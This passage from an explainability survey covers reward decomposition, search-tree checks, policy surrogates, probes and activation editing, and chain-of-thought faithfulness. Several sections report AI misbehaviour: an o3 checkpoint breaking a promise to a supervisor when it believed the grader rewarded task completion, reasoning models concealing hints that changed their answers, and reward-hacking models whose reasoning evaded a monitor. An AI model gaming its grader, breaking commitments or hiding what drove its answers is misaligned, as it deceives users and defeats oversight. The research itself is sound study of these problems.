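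Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers didn't state these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They also found that describing only one party's preference was ambiguous, since a model might infer that the other party wanted the same.

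They measured the difference between the copies as

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

R₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader rewards that behaviour and the other party opposes it. R₂ is how often it does so when those preferences are reversed. If R₁ − R₂ is positive, the model tends to follow the grader's preferences over the other party's.

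To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, each to please a known party: the grader, users or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible but makes the check imperfect.

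They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership favoured task completion, and the other favoured honesty.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
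|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared in coding style, where the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the rise was smaller and less certain in two of the four main sets. When the model had to choose between two parties and neither was the grader, its choices changed comparatively little, so the trend probably wasn't just a growing tendency to act on the documents. This is strong evidence about these checkpoints on these tasks, but results may differ on other tasks.

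This method requires two parties whose wishes can conflict and a behaviour that shows which one the model follows. Nobody has to know how to solve the programming task or which words in the prompt should matter. But the model must be able to learn about its grader by reading, so the method can't be used on a walking robot with 17 sensor readings.

### Splitting a value into named parts

A Q-value predicts how much return an action will bring but not what that return will consist of. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and others proposed for this purpose in 2019, divides the reward into named parts and has the agent predict each one separately:

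Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each part learns from its own share of the reward, but all the parts must be based on the same future behaviour. Otherwise they wouldn't add up to the return of any single policy.

The driving agent's reward already consists of four penalties. Suppose its critic had learned to predict them separately and gave the following invented values for two actions:

| Part of the reward | Accelerate | Coast | Advantage of accelerating |
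|---|---|---|---|
| Driving below the limit | −4.0 | −9.0 | +5.0 |
| Energy | −3.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Jerk | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Speeding | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | −9.0 | −10.2 | +1.2 |

The agent chooses to accelerate because the predicted gain from spending less time below the speed limit (5.0) outweighs the extra costs (3.8). A person who doesn't know how strongly any feature should affect the pedal could still object that the agent allows too much speeding. The SHAP values for the same car instead attribute the decision to the current speed limit, which is an input rather than an expected benefit.

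Huber and colleagues describe a user study by Anderson and others that compared reward decomposition with saliency maps. Reward decomposition significantly improved participants' descriptions of how an agent worked, both alone and combined with saliency maps. The effect of saliency maps alone was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). The maps also gave no clear advantage when participants predicted the agent's next action.

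Reward decomposition needs a reward that divides into parts people understand. It also only predicts each part, which may not reveal a shortcut the agent is using. In Pong, predicting points won and points lost separately wouldn't show whether the agent was following the ball or the opponent's paddle.

Feature attributions may be easier to check for rewards than for actions, because people often know what they want without knowing how to achieve it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) describes a car that learns its reward function from recorded drives. In the recordings, drivers stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs, but no dog appears alone. The car might therefore learn to stop for pedestrians with dogs, when the designers want it to stop for pedestrians or dogs. A tester looks at the learned reward's attributions for the recorded situation,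 sees that the dogs have little weight and rejects the explanation. The tester then sees attributions from another reward function that fits the recordings. The tester has to know what makes a situation good or bad but doesn't need to think of a dog crossing alone.

This works most clearly when the reward is a weighted sum, because each feature then has the same weight in every state. If either a pedestrian or a dog is enough reason to stop, removing only the dogs from a recorded scene that contains both changes nothing. An attribution that changes one feature at a time could then give the dogs little weight even under the correct reward.

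### Checking the steps of a search

Some agents plan by predicting the consequences of possible actions, and people can check those predictions one at a time. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) built such an agent for Tug of War, a strategy game based on StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes and attack the enemy's bases. The first player to destroy a base wins.

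Every 30 seconds, the agent builds a search tree using three learned components. One ranks purchases, another predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and the third estimates the chance of winning. The agent combines 20 of its own purchases with 10 of the opponent's, then follows each result with 5 more of its own and 3 of the opponent's. This gives up to 3,000 possible states a minute ahead. The agent chooses the purchase that leads to the best outcome if the opponent plays as well as possible. It also splits its estimated chance of winning by how it would win, such as by destroying the top base. It therefore uses reward decomposition even though the game's only reward is for winning.

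Many people could tell whether a single prediction is possible, even though few could follow 3,000 futures. Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours examining games that the agent had lost, mainly the moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. In some predictions, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In others, the choice of purchase in the top lane changed the predicted number of troops in the bottom lane, or an enemy had troops without the building needed to produce them. The reviewers did not need to outplay the agent to find these mistakes, and Lam and colleagues thought it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game.

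Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, made this kind of check searchable. A person writes a query-rule, which describes something that should never or almost never happen, and a program finds every place in the agent's search trees where it does. A rule can describe an impossible state, an impossible change from one state to the next or a broken symmetry. For example, swapping the two lanes should swap the agent's predictions for them. The rule for base health was

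predicted health − current health > 5

In one lost game, the enemy's top base broke this rule in 26,540 of 103,520 predicted changes, or about 26 per cent. Another 663 states broke a different rule because they contained an immortal (a type of troop) but no building to produce it. The researchers suspected that the agent had too little experience with immortals, because it rarely bought them.

Seven graduate students who were new to the agent and the game then wrote their own rules, after a 30-minute tutorial. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the rules of the game, so any violation was a real flaw. Another 12 described things that usually hold, and 16 were wrong because the student had misunderstood something. The 110 usable rules covered four kinds of flaw:

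| Kind of flaw | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect without a cause | 61 | Troops appear without a building to produce them |
| Broken symmetry | 22 | Swapping the lanes changes the chance of winning |
| Value out of range | 20 | A base has more than 2,000 health |
| Change in the wrong direction | 7 | A base regains health |

The largest group within the first kind had 26 rules about impossible predictions of winning or losing. One student found that the agent still predicted some chance of winning in the top lane after its own base there had dropped to zero health.

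Query-rules are partial specifications, and writing them takes knowledge of a game's rules rather than its strategy, so they suit agents that play better than their users. However, an impossible prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a bad move, and this agent won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against other agents. The method also works only if people can read the states in the search tree. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, searches over states in its own internal encoding, so nobody could write a rule about base health for its search tree.

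### Agents built from readable concepts

A designer can also make an agent's policy readable from the start. Delfosse and colleagues did this with the agents that exposed the shortcut in Pong, which they call SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information must pass through on its way to the output. SCoBots have two of these layers:

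image → objects → relations → action

An object extractor lists each object's type, position and other properties. Fixed functions then compute relations such as the distance between the ball and a paddle. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action.

A person can read the tree and remove concepts that shouldn't matter, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. They can also add a reward based on a concept, such as a penalty for being far from the ball. On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary convolutional agents or better, over three training runs for each kind of agent. The comparison somewhat favoured SCoBots because an existing tool supplied the object descriptions, so the agents did not have to recognise objects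 themselves.

Designers have to choose the relations in advance. If they leave out one that matters, the agent may learn a worse strategy or find a substitute. But the full list of relations grows quickly. Ten objects form 45 pairs, so horizontal and vertical distances alone give 90 quantities. Delfosse and colleagues note that too many concepts make training harder and the tree harder to read. For a task that nobody knows how to do well, choosing the right concepts may be as difficult as stating the expected reasons for an attribution.

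### Surrogates and Shapley values

Anyone who already has an agent can train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Li and colleagues built surrogates with the help of Shapley values, in a method later called SILVER:

1. Run the agent and compute the Shapley values of the features in each state.
2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values are together.
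3. Find states about equally far from the centres of two clusters, where the agent should be close to switching actions.
4. Fit a straight-line formula through these states to serve as the boundary between the actions.

In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. SILVER's formula for one agent, trained with an algorithm called DQN, is

f = −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018

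where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The surrogate pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right but isn't moving, f is −0.0725, so the surrogate pushes right. The formula also makes it easy to find counterfactual states. The push would switch to the left if the pole were swinging back at more than 0.0725 radians per second.

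The surrogates for three CartPole agents, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, all reached the maximum return of 500 over ten episodes. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Li and colleagues reported that two surrogates did better than their agents and one did slightly worse. But the formulas they published for the two better surrogates are negative at every position and speed in the standard game, so a car that followed them would always push right and never get out of the valley. The formulas may contain errors or use rescaled features. Anyone can find this problem with a little arithmetic, which is an advantage of readable policies.

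In SILVER, the Shapley values in a state add up to the agent's action minus its average action. Their sum therefore reveals which action the agent took, but it would be simpler to get the action directly from the agent. Qian and Zhao (2026) did this in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* because, with more than two actions, a state can be close to several clusters at once. They still used only one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gave 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner, another Atari game.

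ReShap, a further version by Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary states and trains the surrogate on every state from the agent's recorded episodes. It still uses Shapley values to describe which features matter to the agent, but no longer to build the surrogate. ReShap performed comparably to SILVER on CartPole, so there is little evidence that using Shapley values to build surrogates improves them.

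Qian and colleagues tried three kinds of surrogate. A decision tree applies a series of tests to choose an action, logistic regression gives each action a probability, and linear regression predicts the action's number. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
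| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because they always took the same action, which any surrogate can copy. Linear regression did badly because the numbering of actions is arbitrary. If actions 2 and 8 seem equally likely, it makes no sense to average them and predict action 5.

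A high return doesn't make a surrogate a good explanation. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's return, so it must have behaved differently. It chose the same action as the agent in 73.0 per cent of states. The decision tree agreed with the agent more often, in 78.0 per cent of states, but earned less than half the return. Qian and Zhao found similar mismatches, including a tree in RoadRunner that scored higher than its agent but agreed with it in only 54.7 per cent of states.

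### Why readable policies can mislead

Trees quickly become unreadable as they grow. A tree with three levels of questions has at most 8 endpoints, but one with ten levels can have 1,024. Qian and colleagues cut their trees to three levels for printing but calculated the returns with the full trees, so each printed tree shows only part of the policy that produced those returns.

The tests in a tree may also be meaningless to people. In LunarLander, a tree can test whether the vertical velocity is below −0.05. But in the Atari games, ReShap first compresses the image into 16 unnamed numbers, and its tree for Ms. Pac-Man begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. In both papers' user studies, participants were given a list of feature values and worked out which action a tree would output. This task can show that people are able to follow a tree, but they could do it without any idea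 of what the agent was responding to.

A surrogate that agrees with the agent in most states can still differ from it in important ones. If an agent is close to crashing in 1 per cent of the recorded states, a surrogate could be wrong in all of them and still agree with the agent 99 per cent of the time. Mistakes also accumulate over many steps. If a surrogate has a 99 per cent chance of matching the agent at each step, independently of the other steps, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of matching the agent for 100 steps in a row. After a mismatch, the surrogate may reach states that were missing from its training data, where it is likely to make mistakes more often.

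In the traffic light example, a surrogate tree could match all of its agent's recorded actions and still be wrong about the reason for them. The light and the pedestrian always change together in the recorded drives, so a tree can predict the actions equally well from either one. The tree for careless agent B could therefore be "go if there is no pedestrian". A reader would think that B stops for pedestrians, and would discover the mistake only by testing B itself with a pedestrian at a green light.

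## Explanations from inside the network

Researchers can study what happens inside an agent between the input and the action, instead of imitating its actions. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. If some activations represent "there is a pedestrian in the road", and altering them changes what the agent does, that is fairly direct evidence that the agent uses this information.

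### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

sₖ = wₖ · h

where h is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights, one for each activation. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the network as it was.

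An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect pedestrians from the activations of agent B at the traffic light. Red lights and pedestrians always appeared together in training, so the probe could be right every time by detecting the colour of the light. Even a network that encodes the pedestrian separately might ignore that information when choosing an action. A probe can also compute the answer itself from information in the input, so researchers often train a second probe directly on the input for comparison.

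A researcher can test whether the network uses a concept by changing the activations and letting the network finish its calculation. For example, adding wₖ to h makes the activations look more like those for answer k. If the network uses the concept, its action should change accordingly. This is like a state intervention, except that it edits the agent instead of the environment. It has a similar weakness, since the edited activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces. A good test therefore includes random edits of the same size for comparison.

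### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets on a grid with walls. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained for 250 million steps on levels with four boxes. The agent was given no model of the game for predicting the results of its moves. Agents of this type solve more levels when they get extra time before moving, which suggests that they plan, but learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

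Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts for each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The value of each concept is one of the four directions or "never". They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. A probe that read only the 32 activations for a single square did far better than one that read the game's own description of that square. Across the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

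The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 25 with a short and a long route for it to push a box. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short route. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

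| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly well in some cases. Their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite often. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked and edits using the probe's weights worked four times out of five.

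*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already used similar probes on a related agent. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined that agent's network in more detail. Its activations form 96 channels, each a grid with one value for every square of the board. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 that store future moves. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right. When they erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, since doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

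Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's moves by editing the channels, and compared this with editing through probes. For box movements, editing the channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases and editing through the probe in 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They attribute the gap to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which can happen even when a probe predicts well.

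The network's weights show how it builds a plan. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and cancels it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to choose which weights to edit. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 ones. This is good evidence for their account, because the edit could easily have failed.

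### A goal inside a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two. They could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time from just three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner. Always guessing the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time.

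About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 that seemed to mark where the cheese was. They tested this by replacing the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, and a little other information. Even if they carried only the position, the 40 per cent figure would probably fall short of 100, because two positions of the cheese often call for the same move.

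Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a place with no cheese. But the agent ignored some of these false locations, just as it ignored some real cheese, and it was harder to steer to locations far from its usual path to the corner. Real cheese also attracted the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Reading the cheese's position from the activations without changing them would have shown that the agent had this information, but not whether it would go to the cheese.

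### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The Sokoban and maze researchers knew which concepts to look for. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, likewise started from human chess concepts and found many of them in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead looked for concepts that people might not have. Their method has four steps:

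1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. These are likely to need knowledge that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines that it rejected. Find a vector v for which v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻ at every step, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Among the vectors that qualify, choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.
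3. Check that the concept is teachable. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right move in positions that illustrate the concept, train it on some of them and test it on others. It should improve more than it does after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
4. Check that the concept is new. Keep it only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct v better than activations from human games can.

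The teachability check removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the novelty check removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 per cent. A concept counted as new if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a human player may still have thought of it before.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each was given three or four concepts, solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

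| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the opponent's king enough for White to give up its queen a few moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

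Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the 95 per cent interval at least as wide as 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The earlier version of AlphaZero had to learn more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but there was no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have just primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think this less likely with such experienced players. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that very strong players can learn something from such puzzles, but it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, or whether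 choosing the puzzles by concept made any difference.

Teachability could be a valuable check on complex tasks because nobody has to state the expected reasons beforehand, and the learner only has to do better after seeing examples. However, a test that uses the agent's own moves as the answer key can't show that the moves are good. Someone could learn from examples that the CoinRun agent always runs to the end of the level. They would then predict its behaviour very well in levels where the coin has been moved, even though the agent fails there. This problem is small in chess because AlphaZero's strength isn't in doubt. For an agent that controls a power grid, the learner's decisions would need an independent score, preferably in conditions that the agent never trained on.

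A learner might also pick up a different rule that happens to lead to the same moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) checked whether concept vectors affect AlphaZero's own play. When they pushed its activations towards the vector for a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, especially when the vector was accurate. This supports the method, but the test used only themes that people had already named.

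### Attribution to internal features

In language models, researchers often look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, and each a measures how active that direction is. Most of the a's are zero for a given text. The directions are called latents or internal features, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as angry language. Attribution methods can divide the credit for an output among these features rather than among words or pixels.

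Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using the model's internal features, and calculated each feature's SHAP value for the probe's output. Then they increased each feature's activity in the model itself and measured how much this favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the correlation between the size of the SHAP values and the size of these effects was only 0.256. For the direction of the effects, it was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero.

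Averaged SHAP values did poorly on direction, probably because a feature's positive and negative values nearly cancel over many sentences, so the sign of their average is mostly chance. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. SHAP values for individual sentences did better than averaged ones, but their correlation with direction was still only about 0.14 among active features.

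The SHAP values also explain the probe, not the language model. They were exact for the linear probe, so their weak match in size with the measured effects may mean that the probe relied on features that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

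Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the attributions on sentences they had edited, so they knew which features had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the attributions did so 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

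At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution only to choose which features to test. Their autoencoder typically has two million features, far too many to remove one at a time. They estimated the effect of removing feature i as

δᵢ = −(∇L · dᵢ) × ((h − h₀) · dᵢ)

L is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to give a particular answer, ∇L is its gradient, and h₀ is the average of the activations over many prompts. The first factor measures how strongly the feature raises the likelihood of the answer, and the second measures how much more active the feature is than usual. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between h and h₀.

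One of the researchers' models had trained on inaccurate health information and also misbehaved in unrelated conversations. The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from this model, each pair to the same prompt, and picked the 100 features whose attributions differed most between the good and bad answers. They then turned features up or down while the model wrote new answers, which GPT-5 graded. For comparison, they tested 100 features chosen because their activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. This was also true of a second model, which sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't. The top feature was the same for both models, and turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misbehaviour by 53 per cent and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent. Attribution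 was used to find this feature among two million, but the evidence that it influences behaviour comes from these edits.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models now learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. This text reads like an explanation and takes no special tools to interpret, but it may leave out what decided the answer. To test this, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

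*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such hints significantly more often than earlier models do. Even so, Yanda Chen and others reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models, all trained at least partly with reinforcement learning. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

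These percentages depend on the method used to judge whether a model has acknowledged a hint. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invite the model to agree with someone, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered, and because a short answer has less room for one. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

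Training a model on flawed rewards makes its written reasoning less informative. In Yan and Hewitt (2026), *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, models trained this way mostly kept reasoning about the task as stated, and a second model that read this reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the cases in which they exploited the flaw. Examining a model's internal computation can sometimes reveal what the text leaves out. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases, not evident from the written reasoning, where the model had made up a plausible derivation for an answer it had been given.

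### What people still have to supply

Someone has to say what an internal feature or channel means. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels. Schut and colleagues described one AlphaZero concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warned that such labels oversimplify. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called their most influential feature "provocative", partly because GPT-5 described the model's answers that way with the feature turned up. But the ordinary texts that activated it most were long political arguments, which a person who knew only the name might not expect.

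People also choose how to test these explanations. Bush and colleagues had to design levels with two workable routes before they could test whether an edit changed the agent's plan. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured sentiment with two words, and another pair might have given different correlations. Tests of written reasoning cover only hints that a researcher planted, much as some attribution tests cover only planted shortcuts.

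A detailed and well-tested account of an agent's reasoning doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound. In Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, so it should prefer short routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans don't represent length. It takes whichever route connects to a target first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow only a few squares at a time. They exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They regard the flaw as benign, and in a puzzle game the agent loses only a few points. A delivery robot that chose its routes this way could run out of battery on a detour.
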